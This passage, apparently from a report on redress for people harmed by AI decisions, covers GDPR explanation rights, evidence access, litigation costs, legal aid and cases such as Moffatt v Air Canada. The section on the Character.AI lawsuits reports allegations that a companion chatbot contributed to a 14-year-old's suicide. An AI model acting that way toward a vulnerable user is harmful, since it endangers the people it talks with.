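The law could have avoided much of this trouble by requiring every employer to declare in a public register whether it uses a screening tool. A missing entry would then have been a breach in itself, and anyone could have found it without applying for a job. How well newer notice duties work will also depend on whether people can detect breaches. Illinois has had a notice duty for AI in employment since January 2026, and Colorado has also passed a law requiring notices. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) covers the Illinois duty along with other state and local rules.

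### Explanation rights under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes certain automated decisions must mention them in its privacy information and give anyone who asks "meaningful information about the logic involved". But the GDPR does not generally require the organisation to mention automation when it tells someone they have been refused.

Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly serious effect. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still insist on human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

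The word "solely" leaves a loophole. When a bank buys a score from a credit agency, the bank can say that its own staff decided, and the agency can say that it only produced a number. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would explain its method only in general terms. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Louis had the same problem with SafeRent. The ruling helps less when the score is one of several considerations, and applicants can rarely see how much weight the lender gave it.

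Under the court's 2025 ruling in CK's case, about the refused phone contract, a firm also cannot explain a decision just by handing over a complicated formula. It may be enough to show how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see.

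Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* (2026) that the GDPR lets people take action both against organisations that break it and against regulators that fail to enforce it. The EU AI Act's right to an explanation comes with weaker procedures. They also see a practical obstacle: when several firms build and run an AI system, it is often unclear which of them has the GDPR's duties.

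### Why an explanation is rarely proof

Suppose CK had received a perfect explanation. Whether it would have helped her overturn the refusal depends on what "wrong" means, and a group of German researchers has defined this more exactly than the law does. For a loan, let *y* be 1 if the borrower would in fact repay and 0 if not. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of repayment for people with her characteristics *x*, and let *τ* be the lowest probability the lender accepts. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways in which a refusal can be mistaken:

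- It is normatively incorrect if *y* = 1, because the lender meant to lend to people who would repay.
- It is epistemically incorrect if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, because the lender's own rule, applied to the true facts, would have approved her.

The lender knows neither *y* nor *p*(*x*). It has a model's estimate of the probability and a record of the borrower's characteristics, which may contain errors. Suppose *τ* is 0.9 and the model correctly gives a borrower a probability of 0.85. The lender's rule is to refuse her, yet 85 out of 100 borrowers like her would have repaid. Most people refused in this way were refused by mistake, but none of them can prove it individually. They can only argue that the threshold is too strict, which is a dispute about policy.

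Standard explanation tools do not help much with either kind of error. A tool might show that a borrower would have had a better chance of approval if she had asked for a larger loan. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. But the model may be wrong about people who ask for larger loans, and her own refusal could still be correct. Freiesleben and his co-authors conclude that such explanations seldom give a lender enough reason to reverse a decision, even when they clash with common sense.

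The researchers propose three kinds of better evidence. The simplest is proof that the record is wrong and that the correct entry would have changed the result. A borrower can also point to facts that the system left out and that outweigh its prediction, as Louis did with her landlord's reference and her voucher. Third, she can show that several models, all equally well supported by the data, give different results for her, so the refusal depended on which one the lender happened to pick. An ordinary person could supply the missing facts herself and check the record if she can get it, but only someone with the training data could build the other models. They argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to these kinds of evidence.

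Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find that the kind of explanation ordinary people follow most easily, such as "a loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher", is an inefficient way to discover errors in data or computation. That statement is accurate even if the lender has recorded the wrong income, so it gives the borrower no reason to suspect the error.

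### Evidence and outcomes in 168 cases

Stewart, an independent researcher, looked for signs of the same problem in actual disputes. The paper sorts failed challenges into five types:

1. Opacity: the person does not know why the organisation decided as it did.
2. Explanation without evidence: she has a reason but cannot check it.
3. Evidence without forum: she could show the mistake but has nowhere to take it.
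4. Forum without standards: an appeal exists, but the reviewers can decide as they like.
5. Standards without remedies: she wins and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error and leaves it on file.

Most laws on explanation address only opacity. To measure how access to evidence affects outcomes, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025, covering employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, benefits and online platforms. Challengers had "full" access if they had the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. They had "partial" access if they had outputs or could infer a pattern. A case counted as a success if it ended in a judgment for the challenger, an injunction, a formal regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

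| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference to whether challenges succeeded. Among cases where challengers had access to evidence, 94% succeeded with a detailed explanation, 92% with a partial one and 94% with none. In four cases the challengers had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four failed. The only challenge that succeeded without access to evidence was a dispute over benefit accounts in California, where officials reversed mass lockouts after a public outcry.

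Stewart says these percentages are not causal, so they don't show that evidence raises a person's chance of winning from 9% to 93%. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the data. People who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their case before it counts as a loss. A defendant may settle to avoid handing over embarrassing documents, whatever the merits. Judges may also order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong, and strong claims are more likely to win anyway.

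A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 95 strong claims will always win and 16 weak ones will always lose, whatever evidence anyone sees. If 94 of the strong claims and six of the weak ones obtain access, 94% of the claims with access succeed, compared with one in 11 (9%) of those without it. These rates almost exactly match Stewart's result, even though evidence never changed an outcome in the example.

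Stewart's sampling and coding methods add to the problem. Many of the regulators' cases came from published enforcement actions, including consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, so they entered the sample because they had succeeded. One researcher coded every case. When that researcher recoded 50 cases two weeks later, the answers on access matched 94% of the time, which measures the researcher's consistency but not whether someone else would agree. In borderline cases, challengers counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if they could make only a general one, so a well-argued case was more likely to count as one with evidence.

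Some entries are also doubtful. In at least three of the losses without access, the database lists an arbitration clause as the cause, which would have kept those workers out of court however much evidence they had. All six failures with full access were suits against platforms, and Stewart says they lost because of Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. But courts dismissed *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh* before the plaintiffs had obtained internal documents, and the Supreme Court decided *Taamneh* on what counts as aiding terrorism rather than on Section 230. Stewart describes Louis's case as being about eviction records, but Louis's complaint was mostly about credit history and vouchers.

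The figures on resources are probably the most useful for deciding who needs help, but they also need correcting. The paper says that well-resourced parties, meaning government agencies and public interest organisations, had access to evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases. Its appendix instead shows access in 85 of 89 cases, made up of all 34 government cases and 51 of the 55 by public interest groups, unions and academics. Among people with a private lawyer or none, 23 of 32 had access. Selection affects this comparison as well, but the difference is what we would expect from Galanter's theory of repeat players. Both groups also leave out people who never sued because they lacked evidence.

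### Testing the system with changed inputs

Stewart would let the affected person test the system before any lawsuit. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, she could ask for access to a test version and submit up to 50 altered copies of her application. She would see the scores but not the model's code or training data. The deployer would have to keep the version that made the decision, and if it did not, a reviewer would presume in her favour.

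In the paper's invented example, Maria, who is 58, applies for a senior engineering job. The hiring tool scores her 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She then changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the application | New score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year 1991 becomes 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
| "Maria Gonzalez" becomes "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 | No |
| "25 years enterprise" becomes "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Yes |
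| Older software tools become newer ones | 0.69 | Yes |

If a change turns a rejection into a pass, she would be entitled to appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. Smaller shifts, such as more than 15 percentile points, could also count.

The four results are not equally persuasive. An employer could reasonably prefer someone who knows the newer software, and "full-stack" describes a different kind of work from "enterprise", so those two rows may show the tool working as intended. The new name changes both sex and apparent ethnicity, so that result can't show which of them mattered. The graduation year is much stronger evidence, because it is a poor guide to Maria's ability but a good guide to her age. Even then, Freiesleben and colleagues' objection applies that one of the two scores must be wrong, but it might be the 0.71. This matters a lot if Maria claims she deserved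 an interview, but hardly matters if she claims discrimination, because a tool that marks people down for their age is objectionable whichever score is right. Stewart's rule fits this well, because the test only obliges the employer to explain itself and does not automatically reverse the decision.

People have already used the method informally. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants. According to the agency's complaint, a rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. The applicant needed no special access because the software's rule was crude and she could apply twice. Discrimination would be harder to detect this way in a tool that combines hundreds of characteristics or keeps a record of earlier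 applications. Huang and Grote also propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing.

The main objection to such a right is that applicants would learn to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs, too few to reconstruct a complicated model, and that civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of testers to American landlords since 1968 without anyone gaming the landlords' rules. But most applicants wouldn't try to reconstruct the model, and Maria doesn't need to. After four tests she knows which wording passes, and she could tell her friends. That does little harm if the wording is irrelevant to the job, but more if applicants can lie about whatever the tool rewards without being caught. Stewart rates the risk from applicants who pool their queries as medium to high. For fraud detection, where the people testing might be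 fraudsters, the paper proposes allowing access only through licensed representatives or regulators.

Deployers could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as carmakers did on emissions tests. Stewart suggests surprise inspections and logs that would reveal any difference. The proposal also puts a heavy burden on the person concerned, who must decide what to test and interpret the results. In housing, trained testers do this work. Stewart therefore proposes running a standard set of changes automatically on request, with a report in plain language and public funding for expert help. The paper reports no trial of the scheme, so it is still unknown how many people would use it or whether reviewers would accept the results.

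### Who has to prove it

A person who cannot get good evidence may still win if the law lowers her burden of proof or shifts some of it to the other side. The least controversial step is to make deployers keep records. Stewart proposes that logs be kept for three years, and that missing evidence count against the organisation that should have kept it. Three years may be too short for a case like Louis's, so deployers should have to stop deleting relevant records once someone complains.

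European discrimination law goes further. Once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer or landlord has to prove that there was none. This rule has already worked against an opaque pay system. In *Danfoss* (1989), workers at a Danish company could not tell how it calculated their pay. The Court of Justice held that if a woman showed that women's average pay was lower than men's across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. A trade union could collect such an average, but a single rejected applicant usually can't. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, although a judge may take into account an employer's complete refusal to disclose anything. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier observe that opaque algorithms make this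 rule hard to use, because the burden shifts only after the claimant has made a preliminary case. Test results like Maria's could provide that preliminary case.

For injuries, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker must pay for harm caused by a defect. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so someone injured in 2027 by an older system will depend on the old rules. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show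 that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.

That would help the victim of a faulty driving system or a medical tool that misses a tumour, but not Louis or CK. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not the refusal of a flat, job or loan. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier add that a claimant can get disclosure only after going to court. She must therefore take on the cost of a lawsuit before learning whether she has a case, or accept a settlement without knowing what it is worth.

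The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, would have filled part of this gap. A person who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed her could have asked a court to order the company to disclose evidence before she sued, if the company had already refused her request. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that the company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so people contesting most adverse decisions in the EU still rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law to get evidence.

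English law can make a challenge harder. Until Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Courts now presume that it was, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The person disputing the record must therefore find signs of a malfunction in a system that her opponent controls. Sub-postmasters accused on the basis of the Post Office's faulty accounting software could seldom do this. The presumption suits AI even less, because a scoring model can run exactly as its developer intended and still be wrong about a particular person. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice took evidence on changing the presumption, but only for criminal proceedings. A reform limited to those would not help someone disputing a score with a lender or a landlord.

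## Work out whether a claim is worth its cost

A person who could prove her case may still be better off dropping it, because suing can cost more than she would win. The designer of a redress route can calculate in advance whether a typical claimant would lose money by using it. If so, most people have good reason not to use the route, even if their claims are strong, and the designer should expect few users.

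### The calculation for one claimant

Let *p* be the chance of winning, *S* the sum at stake, *C* the claimant's legal costs, *D* the defendant's legal costs, *F* the forum's fee and *T* the monetary value the claimant puts on her time and stress. The expected value of the claim, *V*, depends on who pays the costs.

- Where each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States, *V* = *pS* − *C* − *T*.
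- Under the loser-pays rule, which is usual in England and much of Europe, *V* = *pS* − (1 − *p*)(*C* + *D*) − *T*.
- In a small-claims forum where nobody hires a lawyer and the winner gets the fee back, *V* = *pS* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *T*.

Suppose an AI system wrongly costs someone 800, in any currency. She has a 60% chance of winning, and an ordinary court case would cost each side 5,000. A small-claims forum would charge her 100 and take time she values at 200. These figures are invented.

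| Route | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | 0.6 × 800 − 5,000 | −4,520 |
| Loser pays all | 0.6 × 800 − 0.4 × 10,000 | −3,520 |
| Small-claims forum | 0.6 × 800 − 0.4 × 100 − 200 | +240 |
| 10,000 such claims in one case costing 1 million | 10,000 × 0.6 × 800 − 1,000,000 | +3,800,000 |

The two court rows don't count her time, which would make them worse. In the small-claims forum, she would gain money on average with any claim above 400, or with an 800 claim that had better than a one-in-three chance. The last row comes to 380 a person if the law lets the claims proceed together and somebody can advance the million. Everyone in that case wins or loses together, so there is a 40% chance that the million is lost and nobody gets anything.

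The loser-pays rule looks better than the American rule here only because she is more likely to win than to lose. She also can't control what the defendant spends, and if it spends 20,000, her expected loss rises from 3,520 to 9,520. Winners rarely get all their costs back. If the loser has to pay 70% of the winner's costs, her expected loss in the original example is 3,820.

The average outcome is a poor guide for someone who will sue only once. Under the loser-pays rule, this claimant will either gain 800 or lose 10,000, and a person on a low income might take years to recover from that loss. An insurer with a thousand similar disputes can expect results near the average, which is one of the advantages Galanter saw in repeat players.

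A claim that would cost more to pursue than it is likely to recover can still produce a settlement offer, because a defendant facing 5,000 in legal costs over a claim for 800 would save money by paying at once. But a firm that expects hundreds of similar claims may fight the first few to discourage the rest. A claim is also hard to value when the person wants something other than money. Small claims courts mostly award money, so one could have compensated Mary Louis but probably could not have got her the flat.

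People are less likely to bring a claim when it costs more. In 2013 the British government began charging up to £1,200 to take a case to an employment tribunal, which had previously been free. The number of claims fell by about two-thirds and stayed down. The UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in *UNISON* (2017), reasoning that no sensible person would pay £390 to pursue a £500 wage claim unless they were almost certain to win, recover the fee and collect the whole award. The government had hoped the fees would deter weak claims, but the share of claims that succeeded fell. Those disputes were not about AI, but a British job applicant rejected by a discriminatory AI screening tool would go to the same tribunals.

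### What the real costs are

Court fees are usually the smallest cost of a claim. On the 2025 scale in England and Wales, an £800 claim cost £70 to start and £85 for a hearing, and a claimant who won normally recovered both fees from the loser. Filing a civil case in a US federal court cost $405.

Lawyers cost far more. The hourly rates that English judges used as a guide in 2025 ranged from about £140 for a trainee outside London to £566 for a senior solicitor doing heavy commercial work in London. The rate for a senior solicitor in a city such as Manchester was £288, so £800 would buy less than three hours.

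Evidence about the algorithm can double the cost of a claim. If an expert charges £250 an hour and needs 40 hours to read the documentation, test the system and write a report, the bill is £10,000, and the work cannot start until the other side has handed over the material. In an English small claim, the winner can recover at most £750 for an expert, which covers three hours at that rate. A cheap forum is therefore poorly suited to disputes about how a model works, unless it has its own experts.

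In privacy cases, the sum at stake is often too small to justify a claim, even in a cheap forum. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that people can claim under the GDPR for distress and similar harm, however slight, if they show that they suffered it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be right for Facebook users who had lost control of their data when outsiders harvested it. In January 2025 the EU's General Court awarded €400 to a man whose internet address the European Commission's website had sent to the United States. With the fee, lost time and 60% chance from the worked example, a €100 claim is worth −€180 and a €400 claim is worth zero. By this calculation, CK, the Austrian woman refused a phone contract, should not have started her litigation.

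### Rules that protect claimants from costs

Some laws make a losing defendant pay the claimant's legal costs but don't make a losing claimant pay the defendant's. In England, this is usually the rule for personal injury claims, unless the claimant was dishonest or broke certain other conditions. It protects someone injured by a faulty driving system, but not a borrower who says a lender's model discriminated against her.

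One-way protection would reduce the claimant's expected loss in the worked example to 1,520, since she would recover her costs if she won and pay only her own if she lost. She could avoid that risk with a lawyer who charges nothing for a lost case, but the lawyer would then need 8,333 from each case won to cover the work on those lost. The losing defendant would pay at most the ordinary 5,000, so the other 3,333 would have to come out of her award, which is only 800.

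American civil rights law makes small claims easier to bring. Under the housing discrimination law that Louis relied on, a winning claimant can recover reasonable lawyers' fees, while a losing one pays the defendant's fees only if the suit was frivolous. The lawyer's pay depends on the hours worked rather than the sum won, so a small claim can be worth taking. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers errors in credit and tenant reports, adds damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful breach, even if the person can't prove a loss.

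In *Buckhannon* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that claimants are not entitled to fees under such laws merely because their suit prompted the defendant to change its conduct voluntarily. A deployer could therefore leave the claimant's lawyer unpaid by reversing a refusal shortly before judgment, if nothing else was left to decide. A new law could prevent this by awarding fees whenever the challenge caused the reversal.

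### Moffatt v Air Canada

One AI dispute closely resembled the small-claims row of the table. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Air Canada refused the refund. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered him a C$200 voucher.

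Moffatt turned it down and went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides disputes of up to C$5,000, mostly from written submissions and without lawyers. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 it rejected that argument, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 for his fees.

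If he had a 60% chance of winning at the start and valued his time at C$200, his claim was worth about C$140. Half an hour with a lawyer at C$300 an hour would have cost more than that.

His case was also unusually easy to prove. He had a screenshot of the false statement, his loss was the difference between two fares, and it didn't matter how the chatbot had produced its answer. Louis's lawyers, by contrast, had to challenge how SafeRent had built its score. A tribunal like British Columbia's therefore suits people an AI system has misinformed or overcharged much better than people it has scored. Even Moffatt waited 15 months from the flight to the decision. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it awarded nothing to any other passenger who had received the same advice.

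### Why lawyers take deaths and not refusals

A lawyer who works for a contingency fee takes a share *f* of the award, so the case pays only when *p* × *f* × *S* exceeds the cost of running it. With a one-third share and a 60% chance of winning, the sum at stake has to be more than five times that cost, so a case that costs 5,000 to run needs more than 25,000 at stake.

The flat that Louis eventually took cost $200 a month more, or $2,400 over a year. A lawyer's third of that would be $800, or $480 after allowing for the chance of losing. Without a law that makes the defendant pay the fees, or many similar claims to combine with hers, no lawyer could afford to spend more than a few hours on it. Damages for a death or serious injury can be much larger because they can cover decades of lost earnings or care, as well as grief. If a case about a chatbot's part in a death costs $400,000 to prepare,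 the lawyer needs more than $2 million to be at stake, which an American jury might well award.

Lawyers compete for such cases. The American firm Wisner Baum advertises for families harmed by chatbots under the heading "No Fees Unless We Win". Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, on the best-known of these cases, records that in February 2026 a Florida firm asked the court for a contingency fee from a pending settlement, and that a former attorney called the firm's claims baseless.

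### The Character.AI lawsuits

That case concerned Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Her claims included wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn (Levine, 2026, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, so the case could move towards disclosure of documents.

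Garcia's case never reached trial. In January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle five cases, including Garcia's, from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability and no details of the terms. Without those terms, the next family's lawyer can't use these cases to estimate *S*. The settlements also produced no final ruling on whether a chatbot's developer is liable for such a death, so *p* remains uncertain too. Other families have kept filing suits, but these are individual, so a family that has not sued has no settlement fund to apply to.

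Even an agreed settlement takes time to complete. The court dismissed Garcia's case in January but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the settlement and dismissal to October 2026, the month Character.AI went bankrupt.

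### When the defendant cannot pay

The formulas so far assume that a winner collects the whole award. Multiplying *S* by *q*, the share of the award the winner can expect to receive, allows for a defendant that can't or won't pay. A British government study in 2013 found that 49% of people who had won at an employment tribunal received the full award, 16% received part and 35% received nothing. If half the winners in the small-claims example never received their award or got their fee back, the expected result would fall from +240 to −30.

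Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year and was losing $8–9 million a month by August, according to figures from the news site 404 Media cited by Bot Mutiny. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million.

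A bankruptcy filing automatically stops most lawsuits against the company. A family with a pending claim or an unpaid settlement normally becomes an unsecured creditor, and is paid after lenders with security over the company's assets and the costs of the bankruptcy. Families whose settlements the company paid early in 2026 are probably safe, but American law sometimes allows a bankrupt company to recover payments it made in the 90 days before filing.

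The families also can't simply pursue the new owner. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The main buyer is a company called Smirks and Pangs. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer's contract of 16 November required a court order finding the buyer not liable for users' interactions with the app before the sale. If the court approves a sale on those terms, the app will keep running, but people it harmed before the sale will have claims only against the old company and the money from the sale.

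That money may not go far, because the company had debts of more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The price in the November contract was $10 million, but Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

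A rough calculation shows what a family might recover. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. If the company kept losing money at August's rate from the filing to the end of December, it would use up $21–24 million, leaving about $22 million. If creditors of equal rank were owed $50 million, each would get 44 cents on the dollar before the bankruptcy lawyers' fees, so a $5 million claim would bring in $2.2 million. If the lawsuits and other claims raised the total owed to $200 million, the share would be 11 cents. The true figure could be higher, because the company may have cut its losses or have other assets. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company's filing put its total assets at between $50 million and $100 million.

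A low *q* also discourages lawyers from taking cases on contingency. If the defendant can pay only 44 cents on the dollar, the amount at stake must be more than 11 times the cost of the case, compared with five times if the defendant can pay in full.

Families may do better claiming from an insurer or from Google. If the company had liability insurance, the insurer may pay some claims separately from the other debts. Google paid $2.7 billion in the 2024 deal that brought the company's founders back to work there (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It could pay any likely award, so *q* is close to 1, but a family would have to show that Google was legally responsible for harm done by another company's app, which lowers *p*.

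People who have not yet sued are in the weakest position. A bankruptcy court usually sets a deadline for claims, and those who miss it seldom get anything from the company. A parent who hasn't yet connected a child's breakdown with a chatbot, a step Felstiner and his co-authors call naming, could lose the claim before knowing it exists. Families could also lose evidence. The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18 to the buyer. That protects children's privacy, but their chats are also the main evidence of what the chatbot told them. Families with possible claims therefore need the court to order the old company to preserve those records.

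To reduce the risk that a company has no money to compensate victims, a law could require developers of products that can seriously injure people to carry liability insurance, as most countries require of drivers. The policy would have to cover claims made after the company has closed, because some victims will recognise the harm only years later. Insurers willing to sell such policies would be difficult to find. Some American insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from ordinary business policies, so a legislature might also have to set up a fund, paid for by a levy on the industry, to compensate victims of companies that could not get cover.

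## Provide help through legal aid, advisers and AI tools

A claim that is too small to justify a lawyer's bill may still be worth bringing if legal help is free. A free adviser may also help people at earlier stages by noticing that a refusal looks wrong, identifying which records to ask for and finding the right forum. This help has traditionally come from legal aid lawyers and advice charities, and some people now get it from chatbots.

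### Who qualifies for legal aid

The Legal Services Corporation, a non-profit that Congress created in 1974, is the main national funder of civil legal aid in the United States. It funds about 130 local organisations, which normally accept people with incomes up to 125% of the federal poverty line. In 2025 that limit was about $19,600 a year for someone living alone and $40,200 for a family of four. They generally cannot take criminal cases, cases that a private lawyer would take for a fee, or cases for most immigrants without legal status. Qualifying doesn't entitle anyone to a lawyer, and offices turn many people away.

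In England and Wales, eligibility for legal aid depends on the subject of the dispute as well as the person's means. A law that took effect in 2013 removed most debt, employment, consumer and benefits cases from legal aid.

| Harm from an AI system | Does legal aid cover the subject? |
|---|---|
| A landlord's scoring tool disadvantages Black applicants | Yes, as discrimination |
| A council's algorithm cuts a disabled person's home care | Yes, as community care |
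| A lender's model counts someone else's debts | No |
| A phone company refuses a contract because of a wrong score | No |
| A benefits system wrongly stops a payment | Not for the first appeal |

A borrower could therefore get legal aid to argue that a lender's model discriminated by race, but not to argue that it used the wrong data. Use of the wrong data is usually much easier to prove, because discrimination may show up only in data on many borrowers. Applicants must also have a gross income of no more than £2,657 a month, a disposable income of no more than £733 and, in most cases, savings of no more than £8,000. Their claim must have a reasonable chance of success. An excluded case can get exceptional funding if refusing the funding would breach the person's human rights.

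Even people who qualify for legal aid may not find a lawyer nearby. The Law Society's *21st Century Justice* (2025) reports that 53 million people in England and Wales, nearly nine in ten, had no local legal aid provider for education cases in February 2024. It attributes the closure of small firms to rising costs and stagnant fees.

### Why more lawyers would not be enough

The American figure of 92% for serious problems that got no legal help, or too little, combines two groups. The Legal Services Corporation's *Seeking Legal Help*, which draws on a survey from the Covid pandemic, found that low-income people sought no legal help for 75% of the problems that affected them substantially. They sought help for the other 25%, but did not get all they needed in about two-thirds of those cases, which adds the remaining 17 percentage points. Even if legal aid offices could serve everyone who asked,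 three-quarters of serious problems would still get no legal help.

Many people do not realise that a lawyer could help. Respondents thought a lawyer could not help with 44% of their problems and were unsure about another 30%. They sought legal help for 22% of housing problems and 20% of employment problems, but only 14% of problems with consumer matters or income support and 13% of those with health care. Credit, benefits and health insurance, where organisations already automate many refusals, are in the categories with the lowest rates. A designer could put the name and number of a free adviser on the refusal notice, so that people see it when they are refused.

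The 92% figure also overstates the need for lawyers, because it includes problems that people sorted out on their own. The Legal Services Board's 32% figure for England and Wales is based on a different definition of need, so the gap between the two is weak evidence of which country has the better system.

### Trials of free legal help

People with lawyers usually do better than people without them, but the lawyers may not be the reason. Lawyers choose promising cases, and people with the energy to find a lawyer may also be good at presenting a case themselves. To measure the lawyers' effect, James Greiner, a law professor at Harvard, and his colleagues persuaded legal aid offices that could not serve everyone to choose among eligible applicants by lottery.

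In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) studied appeals over unemployment benefits in the Boston area. They randomly offered 78 of 207 people help from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office run by supervised law students. The other 129 received the names of other providers. In *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012) reported on a trial of legal assistance in eviction cases. Most of the disputes that reached a court went to a specialist Housing Court in Massachusetts. The same three researchers ran another eviction assistance trial in a general District Court in the state and published the results in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2013. That trial covered 129 cases, according to *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*, its entry in the trial register of the research centre J-PAL.

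| Trial | Outcome | Offered a lawyer | Not offered full representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment appeals | Won benefits | 76% | 72% |
| Evictions, Housing Court | Kept the home | 33% | 34% |
| Evictions, District Court | Kept the home | About two-thirds | About one-third |

Only the District Court trial found a clear benefit. In that trial, tenants who were offered a lawyer also gained the equivalent of 9.4 months' rent on average, compared with 1.9 months for the others.

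In the unemployment trial, the difference of about five points could easily have been due to chance. The 95% interval ran from −6 to +16 points, or from −6 to +9 with some statistical modelling. The offer did delay decisions, which took 53 days on average with an offer and 37 without one. People whom the state had wrongly refused therefore waited longer for money they needed.

That trial measured the effect of being offered representation, not the effect of having it. More than 90% of people with an offer ended up represented, but so did about 39% of the others, who found help elsewhere. If the offer raised the share with a representative by about 51 points and the share who won by about five, then having a representative would have raised the chance of winning by roughly nine points for people who had one only because of the offer. This figure is very uncertain. Greiner and Pattanayak's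 own estimate of the effect of representation ran from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 23, a range they called useless.

Greiner and Pattanayak suggest three reasons why the offer made so little difference. People who phoned the Bureau may have been unusually capable or had unusually strong cases. Those appealing against a refusal won 65% of the time without an offer, compared with 47% across the state. An official also gathered the documents before the appeal and the judge questioned the witnesses, which is much of the work a lawyer would do. Finally, the issues may have been simple enough for people to handle alone. The researchers favour the first explanation, but had no way to test it.

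### Why the eviction trials disagree

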